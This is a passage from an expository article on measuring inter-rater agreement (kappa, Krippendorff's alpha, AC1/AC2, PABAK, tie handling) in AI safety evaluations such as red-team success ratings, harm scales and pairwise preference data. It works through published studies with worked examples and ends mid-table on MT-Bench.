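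Rowe and colleagues also report an F1 score of 0.81 for the model's decisions about which posts described harm. By the identity above, this is the specific agreement between the model and the researchers' final labels. The score comes from 50 posts that the model selected and 50 that it rejected. The published precision of 0.70 and recall of 0.97 imply that 35 of the selected posts described harm, and that one of the rejected posts did too.

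The model selected only about one post in ten from the full collection, so the mix there differs from the sample's. After weighting for that, recall falls from 97% to about 80% and F1 from 0.81 to 0.75. The 80% is very uncertain because it depends on a single missed post, and the 95% interval for one error in 50 would put recall between about 43% and 99%. Specific agreement therefore transfers between samples no better than kappa does.

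When a paper gives percent agreement (Po) and AC1 for a two-label task, a reader can calculate Scott's pi from them, but rounding can make the result inaccurate. The expected agreement used by AC1 is Pe = 1 − (1 − Po) / (1 − AC1), and pi is 1 − (1 − Po) / Pe. For the fixed raters at 2% prevalence, the exact figures give the correct pi of 0.35, but an AC1 rounded to 0.95 gives 0.57. The four counts a, b, c and d take up hardly more space in a paper, and a reader can calculate every coefficient in this dispute from them.

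## How does the rating scale change agreement on red-team transcripts?

Two raters choosing between two labels can produce four combinations. If they score a transcript from 0 to 4, they can produce 25, of which 20 are disagreements. Percent agreement and unweighted kappa treat all 20 alike. Researchers can instead give partial credit for scores that are close, or collapse the scale into two labels. Either choice can change the reported agreement substantially.

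Ganguli and colleagues reduced their rating scale in 2022. Their testers' ratings of their own attacks clustered at 0 and 4, and the testers reported success about 35% of the time. To check whether others agreed, the researchers randomly sampled 500 attacks on a model they had only prompted to behave well and 500 on a model of the same size trained with human feedback. Three reviewers from the freelancing site Upwork read each transcript and rated the attack's success on the testers' scale.

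| Raters | Labels | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Tester and three reviewers | 0 to 4 | 0.32 |
| Tester and three reviewers | 0–2 against 3–4 | 0.49 |
| Three reviewers only | 0–2 against 3–4 | 0.55 |

The cut puts ratings of 0, 1 and 2 in one group and 3 and 4 in another, so two ratings now conflict only if they fall in different groups. Kappa rose because many of the original disagreements were within a group. The remaining disagreements could be between 2 and 3 or between 0 and 4, and the kappas don't show which.

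Leaving out the tester removes three of the six rater pairs on each transcript. If testers and reviewers called attacks successful about equally often, 0.49 is the average of 0.55 between two reviewers and about 0.43 between a tester and a reviewer. Testers knew what they had been trying to achieve and were judging their own work, so some gap is unsurprising.

Ganguli and colleagues summarise the results as "poor to fair agreement", although 0.49 and 0.55 are "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale. If about 35% of the reviewers' labels were "successful", a kappa of 0.55 means that two reviewers disagreed on about one transcript in five. Some disagreement may also have come from reviewers' lack of expertise, which changing the scale would not fix. The researchers doubted whether crowdworkers could judge, for example, instructions for building a bomb.

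### Credit for near misses

Cohen's weighted kappa has the same form as alpha:

weighted kappa = 1 − observed weighted disagreement / expected weighted disagreement

Linear weights multiply each disagreement by the distance between the two scores, and quadratic weights multiply it by the square of that distance. Suppose two raters score 100 transcripts as follows.

| Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Transcripts |
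|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | 4 | 10 |
| 4 | 3 | 10 |
| 4 | 4 | 20 |

The raters agree on 60% of the transcripts. Each gives 50 zeros, 10 ones, 10 threes and 30 fours, so expected agreement is 0.5² + 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.36 and unweighted kappa is 0.24/0.64 = 0.375.

All 40 disagreements are by one point, so the average squared difference is 0.40. If each rater's scores were shuffled at random across the transcripts, the expected average would be 6.48. Quadratic-weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 0.40/6.48 = 0.94. With linear weights, the expected disagreement is 1.88 and kappa is 0.79.

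The 0.94 shows that the raters can tell low-scoring transcripts from high-scoring ones, but not that all the levels are useful. Their kappa is −0.33 on the 40 high-scoring transcripts, where they must distinguish 3 from 4, and −0.20 on the 60 low-scoring ones. A team training a model to predict these scores would have no reliable information about the difference between a 3 and a 4. Warrens (2011), in *Cohen's linearly weighted kappa is a weighted average of 2x2 kappas*, notes that quadratic-weighted kappa can be read as an intraclass correlation, which compares the variation between items with the total variation. Here the gap between low-scoring and high-scoring transcripts accounts for most of the variation.

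Ordinal alpha measures the distance between two ratings by counting the scores between them, plus half the scores at each end. The 200 scores are 100 zeros, 20 ones, 20 threes and 60 fours. The distance from 0 to 1 is 50 + 10 = 60, and the distance from 0 to 4 is 50 + 20 + 20 + 30 = 120. The step from 0 to 1 counts as half the length of the scale because zeros are so common. Ordinal alpha is 0.82, compared with 0.94 for interval alpha and 0.38 for nominal alpha.

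The choice of distance can decide whether data pass the usual alpha cutoffs of 0.667 and 0.80. The 100 transcripts above would pass both cutoffs with the ordinal distance but neither with the nominal distance. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior—and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) applies these cutoffs to an ordinal alpha of 0.91, from five LLM judges using a scale from 0 to 10.

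Weighted kappa, like Cohen's original kappa, compares two raters, so studies with more raters often combine the results from each pair. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), which tests a policy chatbot for students, had three people score the correctness of its answers from 0 to 2. Linear-weighted kappa averaged 0.60 across pairs, and ordinal alpha was 0.687. Fleiss' kappa was lower than alpha because it counts a split between 1 and 2 as full disagreement, and raters often split that way.

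*IMPACTeen* (2026), a dataset on manipulation and persuasion in teenagers' communication, pools all pairs and uses quadratically weighted kappa for the severity of consequences. It excludes responses marked "hard to assess", so the kappa measures agreement only where both raters gave a score.

### Refusals on a harm scale

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) collected 82,256 human ratings of eight models' responses to 726 adversarial prompts. The scale had five levels, from "not at all harmful" to "extremely harmful", and annotators separately flagged standard refusals. When annotators disagreed, they usually differed by one level.

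The study reports exact agreement, Krippendorff's alpha and AC2, which is a version of Gwet's AC1 that gives partial credit for near misses. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) had already published alphas for the four models in the study's first phase, and those alphas differ from the study's.

| Model | Ratings flagged as refusals | Alpha, 2025 | Alpha, 2026 | Exact agreement, 2026 | AC2, 2026 |
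|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63% | 0.818 | 0.936 | 79% | 0.948 |
| Qwen VL Plus | 31% | 0.794 | 0.862 | 60% | 0.840 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 13% | 0.534 | 0.280 | 64% | 0.964 |
| Pixtral 12B | 2% | 0.689 | 0.691 | 46% | 0.773 |

A likely explanation is that the 2026 analysis counted refusals as a separate level below "not at all harmful". Alpha hardly changed for Pixtral, which rarely refused. It rose for GPT-4o, whose many refusals were probably easy to recognise. It fell for Claude, where more than half of the disagreements in the 2025 paper were about whether a harmless response was a refusal.

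Claude's exact agreement also fits this explanation. With refusals included, 89% of its ratings were "not at all harmful", so pairs of raters would match about 80% of the time by chance. If the published 64% is agreement between pairs, refusals must have counted as a separate label. GPT-4o's alpha of 0.936 may therefore partly measure whether people can recognise a refusal, which is easier than judging harm.

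Refusals can't explain the low alphas for GPT-5 (0.276) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.360), because these models almost never gave a standard refusal. Ford and colleagues point out that disagreements about these models were mostly between neighbouring levels, which AC2 penalises only lightly. But an ordinal alpha also penalises these disagreements less than larger ones, and the study's reliability appendix doesn't specify which distance function was used for alpha.

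If it used the ordinal distance, the large share of "not at all harmful" ratings (73% for GPT-5) would help explain the low values. At that share, a disagreement between "not at all" and "mildly" harmful would count almost half as much as one between the two ends of the scale, compared with one sixteenth as much under the interval distance.

The high AC2 values are not strong evidence of agreement either. The published AC2 for Claude Sonnet 3.5's ratings is 0.964, but random ratings in the same proportions would have an AC2 between about 0.83 and 0.92, depending on the weights and on how refusals are counted.

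### Cutting the scale in two

If the researchers cut the scores of the 100 transcripts at 3, every disagreement disappears and kappa is 1. But this result depends on which scores the raters disagree over. In the table below, set A is the original data. In set B, both raters score 40 transcripts as 0 and 20 as 4. On the other 40, one rater gives a 2 and the other a 3, and each rater gives the higher score on 20 of them.

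| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement on the full scale | 60% | 60% |
| Unweighted kappa | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Linear-weighted kappa | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Quadratic-weighted kappa | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Ordinal alpha | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Kappa after a cut at 3 | 1.00 | 0.17 |

In set B, all 40 disagreements cross the cut. Percent agreement stays at 60%, but with only two labels, expected agreement rises from 28% to 52%, so kappa falls from 0.44 to 0.17. The weighted coefficients barely distinguish the two sets, yet a safety filter trained on the two-label version would get labels with perfect agreement from set A and poor agreement from set B.

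Building on a result by Vanbelle and Albert, Warrens explains that linear-weighted kappa is the average of the two-label kappas at every possible cutoff, each weighted by its 1 − Pe. A five-point scale has four cutoffs. For cutoffs 1 to 4, the kappas are 0.60, 1, 1 and 0.52 in set A, and 1, 1, 0.17 and 1 in set B. In Warrens's own example, two pathologists sorted 118 tissue slides into five ordered categories. Weighted kappa was 0.649, but the kappas at single cutoffs ranged from 0.459 to 0.781. Anyone who plans to use a particular cutoff therefore needs the kappa at that cutoff.

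Merging labels can change kappa on unordered scales too. *Cohen's kappa can always be increased and decreased by combining categories* (Warrens, 2010) proves that in almost any table with three or more labels, merging some pair of labels raises kappa and merging another pair lowers it. Merging two labels raises kappa if raters confuse them more often, relative to chance, than they confuse labels in general. In a table of the occupational status of 3,500 British fathers and sons, kappa is 0.182 with the original five categories. Merging them into two gives 0.406 or −0.282, depending on which categories are combined.

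Warrens warns against choosing which labels to merge on statistical grounds alone, because the new labels may be more reliable but make less sense.

### Four actions instead of a severity scale

*Guarding with Judgment* publishes enough detail to test these choices on real safety labels. Its two annotators agreed on "allow" in 15,344 cases, "warn" in 2,974, "review" in 2,256 and "refuse" in 3,213. They disagreed in the other 4,032.

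| Conflicting labels | Cases |
|---|---|
| Allow and warn | 1,468 |
| Warn and refuse | 986 |
| Allow and review | 697 |
| Warn and review | 518 |
| Review and refuse | 281 |
| Allow and refuse | 82 |

The pooled labels are 32,935 allow, 8,920 warn, 6,008 review and 7,775 refuse. Observed disagreement is 4,032/27,819 = 0.145 and expected disagreement is 0.593, which gives the published nominal alpha of 0.755. The same counts give a different alpha if we treat the labels as ordered or merge some of them.

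| Treatment of the four actions | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Unordered | 0.755 |
| Ordered: allow, warn, review, refuse | 0.862 |
| Ordered: allow, review, warn, refuse | 0.858 |
| Allow or warn against review or refuse | 0.780 |
| Warn and refuse merged, others separate | 0.800 |
| Allow and refuse merged, others separate | 0.668 |

*Guarding with Judgment* argues that the actions do not form a severity scale, so an ordinal alpha of 0.862 is not necessarily an improvement on 0.755. "Warn" is for help that is permissible with a warning or restriction, while "review" is for cases that need clarification or verification first. The disagreements support this view. Annotators split between "warn" and "refuse" more often than between "review" and either of them, which would be odd if "review" lay in the middle.

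Ordinal alpha can't show how warn and review should be ordered, because swapping them changes it by only 0.004. Most of its value comes from the distance between "allow", which makes up 59% of the labels, and the other labels. Nominal alpha is the right statistic to report for these data.

When the paper tests safety classifiers, it groups allow with warn and review with refuse. This grouping removes 43% of the disagreements but raises alpha only to 0.780, because expected disagreement also falls, from 0.593 to 0.373. Merging warn and refuse raises alpha more, because annotators confused those two labels 79% as often as chance would predict, compared with 24% for all labels together. But the merged label would cover both helping with a warning and not helping at all, so it would be useless to a system that must choose between them.

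*Guarding with Judgment* also reports a kappa of 0.817 between warn and review. That kappa covers only the 5,748 cases in which both annotators chose warn or review, so it excludes cases in which one chose warn and the other chose allow or refuse. Specific agreement includes those cases and is 0.67 for warn and 0.75 for review. A developer who needs to know how reliable a single "warn" label is should use 0.67.

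### Cutoffs and reported attack success

A cutoff also determines how many attacks count as successful. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers, then applied eight automated evaluators from that literature to the same responses from two older models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. One of the researchers labelled 1,040 responses to one type of attack and counted 48 as successes.

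One evaluator was an LLM judge that scored harmfulness from 1 to 5.

| Scores counted as success | Attack success rate | Kappa with the human labels |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or higher | 4.6% | 0.65 |
| Only the maximum | 1.3% | 0.31 |

The judge gave the same scores in both rows, but the stricter cutoff makes the models look more than three times as safe. With a cutoff of 3, the judge missed 16 of the 48 human-labelled successes and raised 16 false alarms. The published figures imply that with the stricter cutoff it found only about 10 of the 48. Percent agreement falls only from 97% to about 96%, because most attacks plainly failed.

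The stricter cutoff could still be right despite its lower kappa. The human labels come from one person, who wrote the criteria after a trial round, and Wan and colleagues present them as a reference point rather than the truth. Under those criteria, a response to a request about weapons or hacking is a success if it offers steps towards the goal, even if the steps might not work. A researcher who wants to count only the most dangerous responses could reasonably choose a higher cutoff, but would then need human labels that use the same standard.

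Another LLM judge in the study, which gave scores from 0 to 10, was less sensitive to the cutoff. The success rate based on its scores stayed between 5.6% and 6.2% at all the cutoffs the researchers tried, because the scores clustered at the two ends of the scale. Wan and colleagues recommend that papers report the cutoff along with the judge's prompt and model version. Publishing the distribution of scores would also let readers see how many verdicts depend on the cutoff.

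## What is chance agreement when raters choose between two responses?

In a comparison, a rater sees two responses to one request and picks the less harmful one. If the dataset records the vote as "left" or "right", the label gives only the chosen response's position on the screen, which a different response occupies in the next pair. A rater's marginal distribution then mostly reflects how the researchers arranged the responses. Safe and unsafe labels mean the same thing on every item, so a rater's marginal distribution over them reflects the material and the rater's strictness.

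### Random order

Suppose a program tosses a coin to decide which response goes on the left, and two raters see the same arrangement. The less harmful response is on the left in about half of the pairs. A rater who always finds it will pick "left" half of the time, and so will a rater who finds it 70% of the time or one who guesses. If nobody may answer "tie" and neither rater favours a side, then

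Pe = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5

kappa = (Po − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 2Po − 1

Agreement of 80% gives a kappa of 0.60, and agreement of 50% gives 0.

Small departures from an even split barely change chance agreement (Pe). If the two raters' shares of "left" votes are 0.5 + d and 0.5 + e, Pe is 0.5 + 2de. Pe is therefore 0.52 when both raters pick "left" 60% of the time, and exactly 0.5 when either rater's votes split evenly. Researchers can force an even split by entering every pair twice, once in each order, and reversing both raters' votes in the second copy.

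The formula 2Po − 1 is also known as PABAK. It assumes that uninformed raters use both labels equally often, which suits this kind of data because the coin toss makes both sides equally likely to hold the safer response. When the labels split evenly, Scott's pi and AC1 also equal 2Po − 1, so the dispute over which statistic should replace kappa doesn't matter here.

In 1940, M. G. Kendall and B. Babington Smith published a coefficient called u for more than two raters. In their design, each of m raters compares every pair among a set of objects. Let N be the number of comparisons each rater makes. Each comparison has m(m − 1)/2 pairs of raters, and Σ is the total number of those pairs, across all comparisons, that made the same choice.

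u = 2Σ / [N × m(m − 1)/2] − 1

Σ divided by the expression in brackets is the share of rater pairs that agree, which is Fleiss' version of percent agreement (Po). So u is again 2Po − 1, or the average PABAK over all pairs of raters. For example, suppose four raters compare three responses to the same request, two at a time, and their votes split 4–0, 3–1 and 2–2. These splits give 6, 3 and 2 agreeing pairs, or 11 of 18, so Po is 0.611 and u is 0.22. Safety datasets usually have one pair of responses per request, but the formula still works because it needs only the votes on each comparison.

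The lowest possible u depends on the number of raters. Two raters who always disagree have a u of −1. With three raters and two options, at least two raters must agree, so u can't fall below −1/3. This minimum approaches zero as the number of raters grows.

### A shared preference for one side

When both raters see the responses in the same order, a shared position bias counts as agreement. Suppose two LLM judges recognise the safer response in the same 60% of pairs and pick whichever response comes first in the other 40%. They agree on every pair. Each picks the first response 70% of the time, so Pe is 0.58, but kappa and 2Po − 1 are both still 1, and neither statistic reflects the 40% of votes that ignore the content.

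A better design would show each judge its own random order and record which response the judge chose, not which side. The judges would then match on only half of the pairs they couldn't decide, so agreement would be 80% and kappa 0.60.

Current judges have this problem. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had eight language models choose between two placements of an advertisement in the same answer, with ties allowed. The judges failed to adjust their verdicts when the order was swapped on 31.4% of comparisons on average. Between judges that saw the same order, Cohen's kappa averaged 0.40 when the advertisement carried a label and 0.38 when it didn't. Some of this modest agreement could come from position preferences that the judges share.

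### Recording votes by model

Researchers who compare two models often record which model won. Suppose 100 pairs each contain one response from model X and one from model Y, and two raters vote as follows.

| | Rater 2: X | Rater 2: Y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: X | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Rater 1: Y | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 90 pairs. Each gives X 90% of the votes, so

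Pe = 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82

kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

If the same votes are recorded by position, and X was on the left in about half of the pairs of each kind, the table becomes this.

| | Rater 2: left | Rater 2: right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: left | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Rater 1: right | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Agreement is still 90%, but Pe is 0.5 and kappa is 0.80. Renaming the columns has moved agreement from "moderate" to the top of the "substantial" range on Landis and Koch's scale.

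The gap depends on how lopsided the contest is. In the next table the raters always agree on 90% of the pairs.

| X's share of each rater's votes | Kappa by model | Kappa by position |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 70% | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| 95% | −0.05 | 0.80 |

The two codings measure agreement against different kinds of uninformed rater. Coding by position compares the raters with people who toss a coin between the two responses. Coding by model compares them with people who pick X in 90% of pairs, regardless of what either response contains. Two raters of the second kind agree 82% of the time, which gives a kappa of 0 by model and 0.64 by position.

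Position is the right coding for preference data that will train a model. Training uses the text of the two responses and the vote, and the developer wants to know whether another rater would have chosen the same response. Raters who don't know which model wrote which response can favour X only because of something in the text. Counting their shared preference for X as chance agreement would remove agreement that came from reading the responses.

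Coding by model measures something narrower, whether the raters agree on the exceptions. A developer who already knows that X is safer overall may want to find the requests on which Y does better. Each rater names ten such requests, but the other confirms only five of them, a disagreement that the 0.80 doesn't reflect. Specific agreement on Y is therefore 0.50, or 0.44 after correction for chance, which is the kappa by model.

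Model coding is also a useful check when a superficial feature identifies X's responses. If X opens every refusal with the same apology, raters may learn to pick the apology without reading further. They would agree often, and kappa by position would be high. Researchers can also code choices by other features. In harmlessness data, they could record whether each rater chose the response that refused, which would show whether raters agree on the cases where refusing was the worse option.

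If the aim is only to estimate how often X beats Y, the raters' overall win rates matter more than either kappa. Both raters put X's win rate at 90%, although they disagree about ten of the pairs.

### A published case

*From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026), a study of informal model testing, shows how model coding affects real votes. LLM judges compared two models' answers to programming tasks from the viewpoint of invented users, such as a beginner or an experienced developer. The judges could declare a tie but seldom did in their final verdicts. The third column below is calculated from the second.

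| Models compared | Percent agreement | 2Po − 1 | Published Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o | 85% | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B | 82% | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Gemini-3-Pro and Gemma-3-4B | 82% | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-14B | 64% | 0.28 | 0.30 |

The two Qwen models were closely matched, with the larger one winning between 38% and 67% of comparisons depending on the user and the wording of the task. For this pair, the published kappa is almost the same as 2Po − 1. In the top row, where agreement is 85% and kappa is 0.38, kappa is about half of 2Po − 1. Itzhak and colleagues note that this can happen when one model wins most items. The top row's figures imply a split of roughly 86 to 14, which fits the published win rates.

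The judges had much higher percent agreement when comparing GPT-5.1 with GPT-4o than when comparing the two Qwen models, but kappa was similar for both pairs. Percent agreement is the more useful statistic for predicting whether a second judge would pick the same answer.

The study also calculated agreement separately for each condition and then averaged the results, which matters because the winner changed between conditions. With the original wording of one set of tasks, GPT-5.1 won only 9% of the comparisons with GPT-4o for the beginner. When the researchers rewrote the tasks to suit that user, it won 94%. Pooling these conditions with equal weight would bring the overall split to about 60 to 40 and raise kappa to roughly 0.69 without changing any votes. Kappa by position would be about 0.70 with either method.

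### When the preferred response always comes first

Preference datasets often store the "chosen" response before the "rejected" one in each pair. If researchers compare a judge's votes with the stored order, the correct label is always "A". As with the rater who never used the unsafe label, Cohen's kappa is then 0, whether the judge is right 60% or 99% of the time.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) shows how response order can change kappa on RewardBench, a benchmark of chosen and rejected responses. The standard data loader puts every chosen response in position A, which gives every judge a kappa of 0.000. The researchers had predicted kappas no higher than 0.05. When they shuffled the order within each of the 2,981 pairs before judging, the 21 judges' kappas ranged from 0.616 to 0.898.

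Good judges can have a kappa of zero. If the better response is always shown first, a judge that reads both responses carefully casts the same votes as one that picks the first without reading, and no statistic can tell them apart. Relabelling the data afterwards is enough only if the judges saw the responses in random order and the dataset was sorted later; otherwise, the judges must vote again.

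After the shuffle, the correct labels split about evenly, so Pe should be very close to 0.5 for every judge, even one that favours a side. Kappa should then be almost exactly 2Po − 1.

| Judge | Percent agreement | 2Po − 1 | Published kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.6% | 0.912 | 0.898 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 94.4% | 0.888 | 0.886 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.3% | 0.886 | 0.879 |
| GPT-4o | 88.3% | 0.766 | 0.745 |
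| Qwen 3 8B | 82.9% | 0.658 | 0.616 |

The published values are close but always a little lower. For the weaker judges, the gap is larger than random shuffling would explain. Percent agreement may leave out ties or unusable answers that kappa counts. For Qwen 3 8B, this would account for the gap if about 3% of the answers were ties or unusable.

Norman and colleagues call the difference between percent agreement (Po) and kappa "kappa deflation" and treat it as a measure of how far raw agreement overstates a judge's ability. In a balanced forced choice, kappa is 2Po − 1, so the difference is 1 − Po, the judge's error rate. On RewardBench, the 21 judges' error rates average 8.8%, and the average deflation is about 10 percentage points. Most of the deflation is therefore just the error rate, which percent agreement already shows. Their advice to make kappa the headline number does no harm here,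 since a judge that guesses at random gets 0 instead of 50%, but kappa adds no information about the judge beyond percent agreement.

### The 63% agreement in Anthropic's preference data

The best-known harmlessness comparisons come from Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Crowdworkers talked to a language model and chose between two responses at each turn. By late 2024, according to *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, other papers had cited the resulting dataset over 1,000 times and developers had used it to train more than 200 models. The paper reports "poor average agreement (about 63%)", and with two options that gives

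kappa ≈ 2 × 0.63 − 1 = 0.26

The 63% is the agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers, not the agreement among crowdworkers on harmlessness. It comes from about 320 examples in a test set that mixes two tasks, choosing the more helpful response and choosing the more harmful one. About 31% of the comparisons in the full collection behind that test set were about harm, so a sample of 320 with the same mix would contain roughly 100 harm comparisons.

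Bai and colleagues also suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, because a model trained to predict the crowdworkers' choices did several percentage points worse on it than on the whole test set. However, they had already dropped every comparison on which the crowdworker expressed only the weakest preference. Those were probably the hardest to agree on, so agreement on everything the crowdworkers saw may have been lower. There is also sampling error. With 320 independent examples, the 95% interval is about 58% to 68% for the 63% agreement and about 0.15 to 0.37 for kappa.

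Even an exact figure of 63% would leave open what the disagreement looks like. Assume for the moment that researchers and crowdworkers are interchangeable. If a share p of all such raters would choose the more popular response in a pair, two of them agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², and 2Po − 1 equals (2p − 1)². At least two very different datasets give 0.26:

- Every pair has a 75.5% majority for one response. Two raters agree 0.755² + 0.245² = 63% of the time.
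- All raters agree on 26% of the pairs and toss a coin on the other 74%. Agreement is 0.26 + 0.74 × 0.5 = 63%.

In the first dataset, every pair gives some information about which response people prefer, and more votes would make the preference clearer. The majority would choose the more popular response 85% of the time with three votes per pair and 90% with five. In the second dataset, about three quarters of the pairs give no information about preference, and more votes would only help identify those pairs.

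If researchers and crowdworkers are not interchangeable, the published figure has an even wider range of possible explanations, and the kappa among crowdworkers could be anywhere from 0.07 to 1. If the researchers agreed with each other on every pair and each crowdworker sided with them 63% of the time, two crowdworkers would agree on 53% of pairs, for a kappa of 0.07. If each group were unanimous but the two groups disagreed on 37% of pairs, the crowdworkers' kappa would be 1.

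Another result in the paper makes the second explanation less likely. The largest model trained to predict crowdworkers' choices matched the researchers' choices slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. One would expect this if individual crowdworkers were erratic but shared a tendency with the researchers, because a model trained on many votes can learn the tendency without reproducing each error. However, the difference was small and came from the same 320 examples.

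### Repeated votes on the same pair

Collecting more than three votes on each pair can distinguish the 75.5% majority from the mixture of unanimity and coin tosses. With three raters and two options, a pair is either unanimous or split 2–1, and the share of unanimous pairs is always (3Po − 1) / 2, which is 44.5% for both datasets. With four votes, 33% of pairs would be unanimous under the 75.5% majority and 35% under the mixture. With five votes, the shares would be 25% and 31%. With ten votes, the two patterns are easy to tell apart.

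| Split of ten votes | 75.5% majority on every pair | Unanimous on 26%, coin tosses on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 10–0 | 6% | 26% |
| 9–1 | 20% | 1% |
| 8–2 | 29% | 7% |
| 7–3 | 25% | 17% |
| 6–4 | 15% | 30% |
| 5–5 | 5% | 18% |

The first column has a single peak around 8–2. The second has one group of unanimous pairs and another centred on even splits, with almost nothing at 9–1. Real data would probably fall between the two, and the same table made from that data would show where. Ten votes on each of a few hundred randomly sampled pairs would be enough to show the pattern.

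In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) collected repeated votes from language models on questions other than harm. Two OpenAI models each judged 29 pairs of good responses 50 times, with the order shuffled on every trial. The paper's "flip rate" is the share of votes that differ from the most common one.

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mean flip rate | 13.3% | 13.9% |
| Median flip rate | 4% | 6% |
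| Pairs with no flips | 8 of 29 | 10 of 29 |
| Pairs with a flip rate above 20% | 8 of 29 | 8 of 29 |
| Highest flip rate | 46% | 56% |

If each pair had the same underlying flip rate of about 14%, a run of 50 identical votes would occur less than once in 1,000 pairs. These judges produced such runs on about three pairs in ten. Their votes are therefore closer to the mixture than to a uniform majority, with many settled pairs and a minority that come close to coin tosses. (A flip rate above 50% is possible only because the judges could also answer "tie".)

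This reading assumes that the study recorded which response won, but the paper is ambiguous on that point. Yagubyan describes A as the response presented first, and interprets GPT-4o-mini's majority for A on 21 of the 29 pairs as a bias towards the first position. If A means the first position, a judge that always preferred the same response would have a flip rate near 50%, because the order changed from trial to trial. A flip rate of zero would mean that the judge picked the same position every time. If A means a particular response, the flip rates measure instability, but the 21 majorities may only reflect a preference for the responses stored as A. The same counts therefore can't show both instability and a bias towards the first position.

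Repeated votes from one judge also can't replace votes from different raters. Even after 50 votes each, the two models' majority verdicts matched on only 76% of the pairs, with a kappa of 0.51, close to the 0.52 that 2Po − 1 gives. Estimating the majority among people requires each vote on a pair to come from a different person.

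## How should ties be counted?

Many comparison tasks let a rater answer "tie" when neither response seems better. Two raters can then differ without contradicting each other, because one may pick a winner where the other sees no difference. Researchers can count such votes in several ways, and the choice can change the measured agreement on the same data from 60% to 83%.

In the following invented example, two raters compare the same 200 pairs of responses.

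| | Rater 2: A | Rater 2: tie | Rater 2: B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: A | 50 | 15 | 10 | 75 |
| Rater 1: tie | 15 | 20 | 15 | 50 |
| Rater 1: B | 10 | 15 | 50 | 75 |
| Total | 75 | 50 | 75 | 200 |

The two raters pick the same winner in 100 comparisons and opposite winners in 20. In another 60, one picks a winner and the other declares a tie. Both declare a tie in the remaining 20.

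| Rule | Percent agreement | Expected agreement (Pe) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count "tie" as a third label | 120/200 = 0.600 | 0.344 | 0.39 |
| Drop rater 1's ties | 100/150 = 0.667 | 0.400 | 0.44 |
| Break ties at random | 140/200 = 0.700 | 0.500 | 0.40 |
| Give half credit | 150/200 = 0.750 | 0.531 | 0.47 |
| Drop all ties | 100/120 = 0.833 | 0.500 | 0.67 |

Dropping rater 1's ties leaves 150 comparisons, and the 30 in which only rater 2 declared a tie count as disagreements. Breaking ties at random changes each tie to A or B with equal probability, so the raters match, on average, on half of the 80 comparisons that had a tie. Half credit gives half a point when only one rater declares a tie and a full point when both do. The kappa for half credit is the linear-weighted kappa used for severity scores, with "tie" halfway between A and B.

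The first four kappas lie between 0.39 and 0.47, much closer together than the percentages, because the rules also change how often raters would agree by chance. Dropping all ties still gives a much higher kappa, 0.67, because chance correction can't make up for removing 80 comparisons in which at least one rater called a tie.

In this symmetric table, comparisons where the raters pick the same winner outnumber those where they pick opposite winners by 80. Kappa is 80/200 = 0.40 with ties broken at random and 80/120 = 0.67 with ties dropped. Dropping ties raises kappa here only because it shrinks the denominator from 200 comparisons to 120.

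### What each rule measures

Counting "tie" as a third label shows how often a second rater would give the same answer. This suits a dataset that includes ties in what it gives users. However, it penalizes raters equally whether one picks a winner and the other calls a tie or they pick opposite winners, although only opposite winners are a contradiction.

Dropping only one rater's ties makes sense when that rater is the reference, such as a person whose votes an LLM judge should reproduce. The resulting statistic measures how often the judge picks the option the person preferred, among comparisons where the person had a preference. If the judge declares a tie on one of these comparisons, it counts as a disagreement. The judge gets no credit for recognising pairs that the person found equal.

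Breaking ties at random estimates what agreement would have been under forced choice if undecided raters had guessed. But raters who see no clear difference may still lean toward one response, and their leanings may agree or conflict. Depending on those leanings, forced-choice agreement in the example could be anywhere from 50% to 90%. Researchers who need the real figure can ask raters who declare a tie which response they would pick if they had to.

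Half credit treats a tie as the midpoint between A and B and measures how far apart the raters are on that scale. This fits with the common practice of counting a tie as half a win for each model. It requires "tie" to mean that the responses are equally good, so a vote that both are unacceptable needs separate treatment.

Dropping all ties measures how often two raters pick the same winner when both pick one. This is the right rule for finding contradictions, but it rewards raters for avoiding hard decisions. If rater 2 had declared a tie in the 20 comparisons with opposite winners, agreement would have risen from 83% to 100%. It would have stayed at 60% if ties were counted as a third label.

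### MT-Bench with and without ties

The best-known figures for agreement between a language model and people come from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). MT-Bench is a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up, on subjects such as writing, mathematics and coding. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, compared answers from six models, and GPT-4 judged the same answers. The study was about helpfulness rather than harm.

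| | Ties included | Ties dropped |
|---|---|---|
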